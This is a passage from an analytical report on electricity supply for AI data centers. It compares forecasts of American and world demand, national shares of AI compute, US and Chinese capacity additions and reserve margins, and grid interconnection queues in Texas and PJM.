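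Recent chip sales are consistent with the starting point of SemiAnalysis's forecast. Under the growth rate and assumptions used earlier, chips sold worldwide in 2026 will need 18–27 GW of power, most of it in the United States. SemiAnalysis then forecasts that capacity additions will grow by about 40% a year, more slowly than chip sales have grown recently.

However, Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports that the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects total American consumption to rise from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,379 TWh in 2027. SemiAnalysis's additions alone would use about 190–250 TWh in 2027 if they ran at 60–80% of capacity, which is more than the EIA's 184 TWh increase for all users. EPRI notes that new data centers take several years to reach full load, which could reconcile the two figures. SemiAnalysis's forecast may therefore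 be more accurate for the capacity that companies build, and Berkeley Lab's for the electricity they use.

SemiAnalysis's forecast also relies heavily on power from outside the grid. Ontiveros and colleagues expect only about 15 GW a year of new accredited capacity for all users, so most new data centers from 2028 would need their own power plants. If those plants came late, American data center additions would fall toward what the grid could serve.

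The EIA's long-range projections are much lower than any of these. *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers will consume 446–818 TWh in 2050. The lower figure is below the 464 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for all data center equipment and cooling in 2028. In the EIA's high case, the stock of AI servers follows an exponential trend to 2050, according to Utility Dive. The EIA's baseline assumes that the power draw of servers falls by 10% every three years after 2040, beyond past efficiency trends. The EIA counts cooling separately, but that cannot explain a gap of two decades between such similar totals, so the two official sources must start from very different assumptions about AI servers in the 2020s.

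### Forecasts of national computing capacity

Forecasts of national shares of AI compute usually start with chips. The AI Futures Project expects the 2024 split of advanced AI chips, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, to change little through 2027. It argues that a country needs chips before it needs the power to run them, and that the United States can probably find enough power to avoid a bottleneck in 2027 and 2028. It concedes that this argument weakens in the 2030s, when China would be in a stronger position.

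A moderate American power shortage would not overturn this forecast. The United States would have to leave four-fifths of its chips without power before its working capacity fell to China's level. With a smaller shortfall, the country could still lose share to others.

Europe 2031 extends the forecast to 2031, giving the United States a bit less than 70% of AI capacity, China around 15%, Europe slightly above 5% and the rest of the world around 11%. The American share of its 370 GW world total would be about 255 GW, which is close to SemiAnalysis's total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Europe 2031 checks its world total against an estimate of EUV output by Dylan Patel, who is also one of SemiAnalysis's authors.

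The effect of a power shortage on national shares depends on whether chips can move to other countries, which for American chips is partly the American government's decision. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that American AI sites could obtain only 148 GW, the connection capacity that Smith and colleagues calculate for all data centers in 2030. If the chips for the other 107 GW went to countries other than China, the American share would drop to about 40%. Those chips would provide five times Europe's projected capacity. If they stayed in storage, the United States would have about 56% of a smaller world total.

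For Europe, the project adds up known and announced AI data centers of at least 10 MW. The total is about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, with 37% of the 2031 capacity in France and 9% each in Norway and Germany. This growth of about 60% a year assumes that developers complete most announced projects, which requires grid connections. If they completed half, Europe would have about 10 GW, or 3% of the world total.

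Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share to 15%. Old industrial sites in Germany and Poland, some with gigawatt-scale grid connections, would host part of the extra capacity. Chipmakers already produce close to their maximum, so the world total would hardly change, and most of Europe's gain would come from the American share.

Proposals for large data centers have become less concentrated in North America. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the region had 64% of the power in proposals for campuses over 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, down from 80% in 2025. The combined share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Proposals require little commitment, so these shares reflect where developers hope to build more than where they will.

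Measuring AI capacity in gigawatts overstates the share of computing power held by countries with inefficient chips. Europe 2031 estimates that China has about 11% of current AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. It forecasts that China will have 15% of capacity in gigawatts by 2031, but China's share of computing power could be much smaller.

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) forecast electricity demand by company before looking at regions. They use language models to extract plans for new sites from corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage. They assume that each company's sites expand at 15%, 25% or 35%, depending on the scenario, and adjust for its share of AI work. They project that the data centers of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple will use 239–295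 TWh in 2030, up from 118 TWh in 2024.

Chen and colleagues divide projected data center demand in each region by its generating capacity to get a "Power Stress Index". They expect a region with an index above 0.25 to need dedicated transmission lines or extra plants for peak hours. Ireland comes close to 0.5, Oregon exceeds 0.25 and Virginia lies between 0.2 and 0.3, while Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.1. The index doesn't affect the model's demand projections, so projected demand in Ireland keeps growing however high the index climbs. If grid operators refused new connections in the most stressed regions, the national or world total could stay the same, with more sites in Texas and fewer in Oregon. Ireland has less room to shift load within its borders and could lose capacity to other countries.

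The projected growth of 13–17% a year is also well below the 50% growth of AI-focused sites in 2025. The six companies run many ordinary data centers, and the list omits builders such as xAI and CoreWeave. The index is more useful for ranking regions than for estimating their future AI capacity.

### Speculative projects and late ones

Speculative connection requests slow grid studies and also inflate estimates of demand. In April 2026, Texas's grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record peak. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW as "phantom" data centers. Serious companies add to the excess by securing land in several places for one project, so they can move if a site fails. In *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), TechInsights counts over 200 GW of announced data centers worldwide but expects just over 100 GW of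 additions within five years.

A public dispute began in April over whether projects due to open in 2026 are also unreliable. *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that about half of the US data centers due to open that year would be late or cancelled. The figures came from Sightline Climate, a market research firm. According to TechSpot (2026), Sightline tracked 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW and due by the end of the year, found only about 5 GW under construction, and estimated that 30–50% would be delayed or fail. Sightline blamed shortages of electrical equipment and power.

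Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline's list leans toward speculative projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. One developer in Texas announced a 1.2 GW campus but planned only 50 MW for that year, and some trackers counted the full 1.2 GW. They also say the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1% for cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

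Sightline's 16 GW is smaller than the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects developers to add in 2026, which supports the claim that the list is incomplete. The small revisions are weaker evidence, because they show only that SemiAnalysis saw little reason to change a forecast it sells. But the IEA's satellite tracking, which does not depend on either firm, found that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which would be hard to achieve if half of all serious projects were stalled.

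Many data center delays have nothing to do with the grid. Nebius, a cloud company, expected 100 megawatts at its New Jersey site by the end of 2025 but had about 25. Its builder received equipment late and then took longer than planned to install the cooling. SemiAnalysis still considers the project fast by industry standards.

When construction is growing this quickly, even ordinary delays matter for national totals. If every project in SemiAnalysis's forecast slipped by one year, the capacity added by the end of 2030 would fall by more than a third, from 236 GW to 152 GW, even if no project failed.

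### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of data center electricity use have held up better than the assumptions behind them. In 2024 Berkeley Lab projected that data centers would use 6.7–12% of American electricity by 2028, and Smith and colleagues' new central figure for that year falls in the middle of that range. Yet estimates of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 fell by as much as half between editions, while projected revenue rose, because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. The errors in the assumptions partly cancelled out. Consumption in 2024 was at the low end of the earlier report's estimates.

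The IEA's forecasting record is good but short. Its 2025 report projected that data centers would use about 945 TWh worldwide in 2030, its 2026 report gives almost the same figure, and consumption in 2025 grew as the agency had expected. But Smith and colleagues, using a broadly similar method, get a figure for the United States about 50% higher than the roughly 430 TWh in the IEA's 2025 report. They attribute the difference to assumptions about server and chip shipments.

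In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues raised EPRI's projections for American data centers by about 60% between 2024 and 2026, because developers had announced and started so many new sites. Forecasters can use completion rates to discount speculative projects, but these rates cannot account for projects that developers have yet to announce.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast 435 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031, which draws on the group's newer work, forecasts 370 GW by 2031 because chipmaking is slowing growth sooner than expected. China may now have about 5% of the world's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. That is well below the 15% share it was forecast to hold through 2027, though the two figures come from different counts.

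EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast of American AI capacity probably started too low. It put capacity at around 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Epoch AI's later count of chip sales suggests that 18–24 GW was running worldwide at the end of 2025. A 75% share would have given the United States 13–18 GW, and its capacity would pass 50 GW well before 2030 if growth stayed close to recent rates.

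Utilities' forecasts of total demand look more doubtful. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030 by dividing their projection by a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. That implies total consumption of about 5,500 TWh. Demand would have to grow by about 8% a year for three years to reach that level from the EIA's figure for 2027. It grew by 2.1% a year over the past five years, according to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). If total demand grows more slowly than utilities expect, data centers will make up a larger share of it, but they will face less competition for new power plants.

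## How fast countries add generating capacity

In 2025 China added about ten times as much nameplate capacity as the United States, but its electricity consumption grew only about four times as much. The number of new data centers each grid could serve depends on accredited capacity, how many old plants close, and how much of the new supply other users take, so neither ratio measures it.

### Nameplate additions

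China's reported addition of about 540 GW in 2025 agrees with its official totals. The National Energy Administration (NEA) reported that total capacity rose 16.1% to 3,890 GW by the end of the year, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). That implies growth of about 540 GW, and Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) gives the NEA's figure as 543 GW. Solar made up 315 GW of the addition and wind 119 GW, leaving about 109 GW from other sources. Most of that was thermal, chiefly coal. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that thermal capacity grew 6% to just over 1,500 GW, an increase of roughly 85 GW.

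Solar capacity can be measured in direct current (DC), which panels produce, or alternating current (AC), which inverters supply to the grid. The DC figure is usually higher because developers install more panels than the inverters can handle at full sun. The NEA's 315 GW is an AC figure. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a survey by the energy think tank Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), puts China's solar additions at 378 GW in DC terms. Comparing that with an American AC figure would overstate China's additions relative to America's by a fifth.

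The United States added 53 GW in 2025, its largest yearly total since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The 63 GW figure sometimes cited for 2025 is probably a plan. In mid-2025, developers still expected to add 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar*. They fell about 17% short. They plan to add 86 GW in 2026, which the same shortfall would reduce to about 71 GW.

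The American total for 2025 includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. The breakdown of the Chinese total indicates that it includes few batteries, so a comparison without batteries is closer to 543 GW for China and 38 GW for the United States.

China's capacity additions have since slowed. Its total capacity reached 4.16 terawatts at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% from a year earlier, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That is an increase of about 410 GW, including about 190 GW of solar and about 120 GW of wind. Solar accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. Developers had rushed to finish projects before new rules on wind and solar payments took effect in June 2025, so the 2025 figure was unusually high. The research firm BloombergNEF nonetheless projects that China will add more than 3.4 terawatts over five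 years, or about 680 GW a year, which is more than the 2025 record.

The European Union added over 65 GW of solar and about 15 GW of wind in 2025. India added 38 GW of solar, 6.3 GW of wind and 4 GW of hydropower. Japan added 0.57 GW of wind, not counting solar. Saudi Arabia's solar capacity grew from under 0.5 GW in 2020 to over 11 GW in 2025, or about 2 GW a year, according to Gas Processing News' *China's epic renewables boom lifts it into rare clean capacity club*. Fossil fuels still make up around 90% of Saudi generating capacity, so solar alone is a poor guide to how fast the Gulf can add capacity.

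### Terawatt-hours

The ranking changes when growth is measured in energy rather than capacity. Fulghum and colleagues calculate demand as generation plus net imports, so it tracks generation closely in countries that trade little electricity. By their count, demand in 2025 grew by 503 TWh in China, 131 TWh in the United States, 49 TWh in India, 13.5 TWh in the EU and 13.4 TWh in Japan. The EU added more nameplate capacity than the United States, but its demand grew by about a tenth as much.

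Growth in terawatt-hours generated is a flawed measure for forecasting because it depends on demand as well as on how much power plants could have supplied. In China, output from renewables and nuclear plants grew by 561 TWh, more than demand did, so fossil generation fell by 56 TWh even though the thermal fleet grew by 6% that year.

Weather also affects how much generation grows in a year. Low wind and low rainfall cut European wind and hydropower output by 55 TWh in 2025, which offset most of the 60 TWh gain from solar. A mild summer reduced India's use of electricity for cooling by an estimated 32 TWh. For 2026, IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts growth of 7% in India and close to 2% in the United States. Based on 2025 consumption, those rates equal increases of about 145 TWh and 90 TWh. India would therefore overtake the United States in TWh added per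 year, even if neither country suddenly changed how fast it builds capacity.

### Accredited capacity, worked through

The percentages that CSIS took from PJM give a rough conversion from nameplate to accredited capacity, but they do not include batteries. A battery can discharge for only a few hours, so its rating depends on how long shortages last, and 50% is an assumption here. Applied to the American plans for 2026, with retirements from EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026), the ratings give:

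| American plans for 2026 | Nameplate (GW) | Rating | Accredited (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 13% | 6 |
| Batteries | 24.0 | 50% (assumed) | 12 |
| Wind | 11.8 | 34% | 4 |
| Gas | 6.3 | 78% | 5 |
| Coal retirements | −6.4 | 84% | −5 |
| Gas retirements | −4.6 | 78% | −4 |
| Net change | 74.5 | | 18 |

Solar makes up half of the planned additions by nameplate capacity but only about a fifth by accredited capacity. Gas adds nearly as much accredited capacity as solar with a seventh of solar's nameplate capacity. The net change in accredited capacity depends most on the rating given to batteries. It would be 13 GW at a 30% rating and 22 GW at 70%.

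Developers in the United States added 58 GW in 2002, of which 57 GW was gas, according to Modern Power Systems. Under the same conversion, that gas would count for about 44 GW at today's rating. The 2026 plan is about 50% larger by nameplate capacity, but its additions would count for only 27 GW after conversion, before subtracting retirements.

Plant retirements are the least predictable part of net capacity growth. Owners planned to close 12.3 GW in 2025 but closed only 4.6 GW, after the Department of Energy issued emergency orders to keep several coal plants open. If owners carried out the same share of their planned 2026 retirements, the net gain in accredited capacity would be about 23 GW instead of 18 GW. Old plants that stay open do not count as construction, but they serve load just as well until they close.

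The American figure for 2025 is about 14 GW. This estimate combines the EIA's solar and battery additions with the net changes North American Clean Energy reports: 6.2 GW more wind, 5.7 GW more gas and 4.4 GW less coal.

At the same PJM ratings, China's 2025 additions total about 154 GW: 41 GW each from solar and wind, 71 GW from thermal plants and 1 GW from nuclear. This excludes about 23 GW from other plants, probably mostly hydropower. PJM's ratings may fit China badly, since China's power supply can be tightest at different times of day and year. But thermal plants alone would give China five times the American total, so its lead does not depend on how much credit solar gets. The solar slowdown also matters little on this measure, because a drop of about 130 GW in yearly solar additions reduces accredited additions by only 17 GW.

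Nuclear power could add more capacity later. China has 36 reactors under construction with a combined capacity of 38.9 GW, according to EIA's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026), and its recent reactors took five to seven years to build. That pace suggests China will add around 6 GW of nuclear capacity a year, nearly all of it accredited.

| | Nameplate added in 2025 | Demand growth in 2025 | Accredited capacity added in 2025 (rough) |
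|---|---|---|---|
| China | 543 GW | 503 TWh | 154 GW |
| United States | 53 GW | 131 TWh | 14 GW |
| European Union | 80 GW (solar and wind) | 13.5 TWh | 12–14 GW before retirements (solar and wind) |
| India | 48 GW (solar, wind and hydropower) | 49 TWh | 7 GW (solar and wind) |
| Japan | 0.57 GW (wind) | 13.4 TWh | No estimate |
| Saudi Arabia | About 2 GW a year since 2020 (solar) | No comparable figure | No estimate |

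The EU leads the United States in nameplate capacity but not in accredited capacity, and counting European coal retirements would lower the EU's figure further. India's figure is certainly too low because it leaves out hydropower and any new coal plants.

### How much spare capacity the United States has

SemiAnalysis's estimate of American additions is close to these. Ontiveros and colleagues expect barely 15 GW of net new accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. They track 40,000 generating units and forecast the quarter when each new one will start operating. They rate each plant with their own model of effective load carrying capability (ELCC), and the ratings vary by region. ELCC, the usual method of accreditation, estimates how much more demand the grid can serve with a plant than without it, at the same risk of shortages.

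Headroom is the accredited capacity left after a region has covered its peak demand and required reserve margin. A grid with 115 GW of accredited capacity, a peak of 100 GW and a required margin of 15% has no headroom. If it adds 5 GW of accredited capacity and data centers that raise peak demand by 5 GW, it has 120 GW but needs 120.75 GW, so its headroom is −0.75 GW. Using this method, Ontiveros and colleagues find that American headroom is already approaching zero and turns negative by 2027.

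Negative headroom means that the grid can no longer meet its reliability standard while serving all the expected load, not that there will be blackouts in 2027. Operators can respond by delaying new connections, keeping old plants open or accepting a higher risk of shortages. A national total also hides regional differences, which matter because transmission limits how much of one region's surplus can reach another.

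SemiAnalysis's ratings are proprietary. The rough estimates of 14 GW for 2025 and 18 GW for 2026 support its figure for additions, but they rely on similar ratings, so the check is not fully independent. They do not test the headroom estimate, which also depends on a forecast of peak demand in every region.

New gas plants could raise additions later in the decade. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, find that planned gas plants are now comparable to planned solar and wind after adjusting for how much each type runs. They also point to the shortage of gas turbines as an obstacle. Little of this gas capacity will arrive soon. North American Clean Energy's *During the Past Year, Renewables & Battery Storage Added 61.3-GW* reports that American fossil and nuclear capacity should shrink by almost 4.7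 GW by the end of May 2027.

Data centers also have to share new grid capacity with other users. With a 15% reserve margin, 15 GW of accredited capacity supports about 13 GW of new peak load. The IEA expects American demand to grow by nearly 2% a year through 2030, with data centers accounting for around half of the increase, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. BloombergNEF puts their share at 38%. On these estimates, other users would add 45–56 TWh a year, an average draw of 5–6 GW and more at peak. That would leave at most 7–8 GW a year for data centers.

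That is less than any of the fast-growth forecasts require. Berkeley Lab's central projection implies that the average draw of American data centers will rise by almost 9 GW a year. The 21 GW of sites that SemiAnalysis expects in 2026 would draw 13–17 GW if they ran at 60–80% of capacity. Either many of those sites will supply their own power or cut their use at peak times, or the grid will have to run with smaller reserves.

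### Data centers at 19% a year, the grid at 2%

*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that since 2000 power to American data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%. Data center power therefore seems to be growing about ten times as fast as grid capacity. This popular comparison leads to a similar conclusion, but the reasoning behind it is weaker.

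Data centers are growing faster than the American grid in percentage terms, but the grid is adding about twice as many gigawatts a year. Howden estimates that data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Global Energy Monitor's database of power plants lists that capacity as 1,272 GW, so data centers took about 64 GW. Growth of 19% adds 12 GW to that in a year, while growth of 2% adds 25 GW to the grid. If both rates held, data centers' annual additions would not exceed the grid's until about 2030.

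Howden also estimates that data centers would need to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%, though it considers the 110 GW unlikely. The estimate depends almost entirely on the fixed share. Five years of growth at 19% a year multiplies data center demand by 2.4, while five years at 2% multiplies grid capacity by 1.1, so more than half of the demand would have to be met from outside the grid. But data centers aren't required to stay at 5%, and they could take 10% if other users' demand grew slowly.

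The comparison also understates the problem in two ways. The grid's 25 GW is nameplate capacity, and the accredited gain is closer to 15 GW. The average data center growth rate since 2000 is also too low for the current boom, since SemiAnalysis's 21 GW for 2026 would be growth of about a third. On those figures, data centers would need more new capacity in one year than the accredited capacity the whole country adds. These absolute amounts, rather than the ratio of 19 to 2, are good reason to expect a shortage.

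### China's reserve margin

Fishman's claim that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100% has the opposite problem, because it probably counts every gigawatt of wind and solar in full. Roytburg gives no peak load, so testing the claim requires assuming one. China used 10,573 TWh in 2025, an average of about 1,207 GW. If the peak was 25–50% above the average, it was between 1,510 and 1,810 GW. The lower end is more likely, since heavy industry uses much of China's electricity and many factories run day and night.

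Against that peak, 3,890 GW of nameplate capacity gives a margin of 115–158%, which is consistent with Fishman's claim. Accreditation then removes most of it:

1. At PJM's ratings, China's 1,200 GW of solar and 640 GW of wind count for only about 374 GW. With all other plants still at full nameplate, the margin falls to 34–61%.
2. Discounting the other plants as well, with thermal at 84%, nuclear at 95% and the remaining 490 GW or so (mostly hydropower) at an assumed 50%, brings it down to 7–28%.

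The right range to compare with the American 15% depends on how each American grid treats its own thermal plants, which varies. With the first range, China's margin is two to four times the American one. With the second, China may have little advantage in the hour when supply is tightest. China probably has a larger margin, but far less than the "twice the capacity it needs" that Roytburg's article describes.

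Outside peak hours, China's surplus is large and much easier to establish. Fossil plants supplied 58% of the country's electricity in 2025. Their output averaged about 700 GW, less than half of their 1,500 GW capacity. Running them at 60% of capacity would yield about 1,750 TWh more a year, nearly twice what the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030, but it would also burn more coal and increase emissions. Fishman's point that China can fall back on idle coal plants therefore holds even if his reserve margin is wrong.

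China's spare generating capacity is also growing. In the first ten months of 2026, the average Chinese plant produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, 214 hours less than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Some of that decline reflects the growing share of solar, which produces nothing at night. Goldman Sachs analysts cited by Energy Connects expect China's spare capacity in 2030 to exceed three times the power demand of all the world's data centers. On the IEA's forecast of average demand, that spare capacity would be more than 320 GW. China could reach this level if it keeps adding thermal plants at the current rate and other demand does not use up the added capacity.

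Demand from outside data centers is the larger uncertainty. BloombergNEF expects data centers to account for 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and for 2% of total demand in 2030. Factories, electric vehicles and air conditioners will account for most of the remaining growth, so how long China's surplus lasts will depend far more on them than on data centers.

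## Connection queues, permits and transmission in the United States

If the American grid can spare only 7–8 GW a year for data centers, connection delays matter a great deal. Power plants and data centers wait in separate queues, and a delay in either can hold back computing capacity. How much new rules could shorten these delays before 2030 depends on whether they come mostly from procedures or from missing lines and substations.

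### From request to connection

In *Queued Up*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey of power plant queues, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) describe a process that is broadly the same across the country. With details from Works in Progress, the steps are:

1. **Request.** The developer applies to the grid operator or utility, pays a deposit and, under current federal rules, shows that it controls at least 90% of the site.
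2. **Impact study.** The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant connected. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator identifies the necessary upgrades and estimates their cost.
3. **First decision.** The developer sees the estimate and continues or withdraws. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. **Facilities study.** The operator designs the physical connection and gives the developer a second quote. By now the developer has to control the whole site.
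5. **Agreement.** The two sides sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the plant's operating terms and its share of the costs.
6. **Construction.** The utility builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant.

The cost of upgrades can decide whether a plant is worth building. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* cites older Berkeley Lab data in which connecting a solar farm cost an average of $243 per kilowatt, or about $49 million for a 200 MW farm.

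A data center's path is similar, although utilities and state regulators set most of the rules. The developer asks the local utility for a number of megawatts by a certain date. The utility checks whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load in the hour of highest demand, then plans and prices any upgrades. The developer signs an agreement and commits money. After construction, both sides test the connection before the site can draw power. The utility's studies mainly cover lines and substations, and grid operators have different ways of separately assessing whether there are enough power plants to serve the load.

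### Why one withdrawal forces new studies

Suppose a line has room for 500 MW and three plants apply in turn. Plant A needs 400 MW and fits. Plant B needs 300 MW, which would overload the line, so the operator assigns it the cost of a $60 million upgrade that adds 600 MW of room. Plant C also needs 300 MW. The operator studies it as if B's upgrade already existed, so C pays nothing.

If B withdraws, nobody builds the upgrade, and A and C together need 700 MW on a line with room for 500 MW. The operator has to restudy C, which now faces the $60 million bill. C may then withdraw too, which changes the results for every project behind it in the queue. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

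Texas's main grid operator, ERCOT, found the same problem in its queue for large loads, where each large new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along (ERCOT, 2026). Its process of studying projects one at a time suited a queue of 40 to 50, but it received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

The usual remedy is a cluster study, in which the operator studies a group of projects together and divides the cost of shared upgrades among them, so that one project's exit has less effect on the others. In Order 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, required cluster studies for power plants. The order also raised deposits and introduced financial penalties for operators that finish studies late. It took effect in most regions in 2024.

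Order 2023 does not cover data center connections, and Virginia still studies large loads one at a time. In July 2026, the governor's office asked state regulators to require cluster studies for these loads too, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

### The power plant queue is shrinking

Berkeley Lab counted 2,061 GW of power plants and storage in the queue at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. That was 10% less than a year earlier and down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports 1,919 GW in the queue at the end of June 2026.

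These figures contradict Works in Progress, which argued in June 2026 that reforms such as cluster studies had not stopped the backlog from growing. But a shorter queue does not by itself produce more power plants, and much of the decline came from developers giving up on projects. Some of the decline was administrative, as when PJM removed 353 projects totaling 43 GW in the spring of 2026 because they had not reapplied under its new process.

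Power plants still take years to get from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. Rand and colleagues found that the typical plant completed in 2024 took 55 months, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 months in 2008. Works in Progress gives the same 55 months for 2023, and Berkeley Lab's newest figure is more than five years. Interconnection.fyi reports a median of 5.5 years for plants completed in 2025 and 4.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2026.

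The improvement in 2026 is little evidence of how well Order 2023 works. A plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years had applied in 2021, long before the order took effect, so completed plants will not provide a full test of the new rules until about 2029. The time that unsuccessful projects spend in the queue responds sooner. Developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 40 months in 2024. The new process therefore seems to be weeding out weak projects earlier, as FERC intended.

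By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020 was operating, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% of projects drop out even after signing a connection agreement, which suggests that connection studies are only one of their problems.

Projects totaling 536 GW already have a draft or signed agreement, which supports the same conclusion. At the PJM ratings used earlier, with batteries again at an assumed 50%, they would provide about 175 GW of accredited capacity. If 40% of them fail, about 105 GW remains, or seven years of additions at the 15 GW a year that SemiAnalysis expects. Nearly half of that would come from batteries, so the estimate is sensitive to their rating. Still, a large amount of capacity has passed most of the connection process and is waiting for other things, such as financing, permits, equipment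 or the grid upgrades.

### Texas's 474 GW queue

The Texas queue for large loads shows how far requests can exceed plausible demand. In October 2025, data centers alone had requested 143.5 GW, according to Works in Progress, while the state's record demand was 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT. The full queue, which includes other large users, grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It had reached an estimated 474 GW by August 2026, according to Walton (2026) in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. This was more than five times the new demand record of 91.1 GW, set in July.

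Speculative and duplicate requests make the queue a poor forecast of demand. James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, said that load queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" and blamed speculation by developers (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). His remark is more credible because Vistra sells electricity and would normally benefit from high expectations of demand. But Vistra also owns existing plants and could lose money if inflated forecasts attracted too many competitors.

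lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a third-party tally of ERCOT's presentations, shows about 439 GW in the large-load queue in May 2026. As of March, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to draw power, and 3.9 GW was operating. The operating load is less than 1% of the queue, but that share is a poor estimate of the completion rate because at least 85% of the requests had arrived since the end of 2024, too recently for most developers to have built anything.

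Texas is now trying to separate serious requests from the rest. In June 2026 state regulators approved "Batch Zero", the first American process in which a regional grid operator studies and allocates capacity to large loads in batches. It sorts projects of 75 MW or more into three classes:

- Base load consists mostly of projects that have completed earlier studies. They keep the capacity those studies gave them.
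- Studied load consists of less advanced projects. After one study of the whole system, each gets all or part of the capacity it requested, or waits for a later batch.
- Excluded load has to wait for a future batch. Applications for the next one open in summer 2027.

Developers in Batch Zero will have to post financial security and prove they control their sites by mid-2027. This should reveal more about real demand than the length of the queue.

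Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had 312 GW of large-load requests at the end of September, including 293 GW from data centers. Oncor submitted 45 GW to Batch Zero, and ERCOT provisionally classed 24 GW as base load and 21 GW as studied load. The 45 GW is about a seventh of Oncor's requests, though some of the others may qualify for later batches. It also exceeds Oncor's record load of 33.3 GW, so serving even this smaller set of requests would require a much larger grid.

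On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data center before approving its connection (Soos 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*). BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT missed its August deadline and issued conditional classifications on September 3 (Baker Botts 2026, *ERCOT Batch Zero*). Developers keep their place only if the audit, due in December, confirms what they told ERCOT. Even then, they are not guaranteed grid capacity (Data Center Frontier, *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*).

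### What Texas and PJM show about rules

Texas and PJM differ most in how they connect power plants and pay for them. Texas lets a plant start before the utility has finished every upgrade, on condition that ERCOT can reduce the plant's output when lines are full. ERCOT calls this "connect and manage", and Works in Progress credits it with much of the speed of the Texas queue, the fastest in the country. Other operators offer something similar, but a plant that accepts it gives up capacity payments, which it could earn for being available when supply is tightest. Nationally, 87% of requested capacity is for the slower, firm service. Texas has no capacity payments and instead rewards available plants through very high prices during shortages.

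| | Texas | PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Usual connection for power plants | Non-firm | Firm |
| Reward for being available | High prices during shortages | Capacity auctions |
| Data center lead time | 2.5 years (Dallas) | 7 years (Virginia) |
| Data centers already operating there | 1.8 GW | 11.3 GW |

The data center figures come from a review of how AI data centers connect to power systems, *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026).

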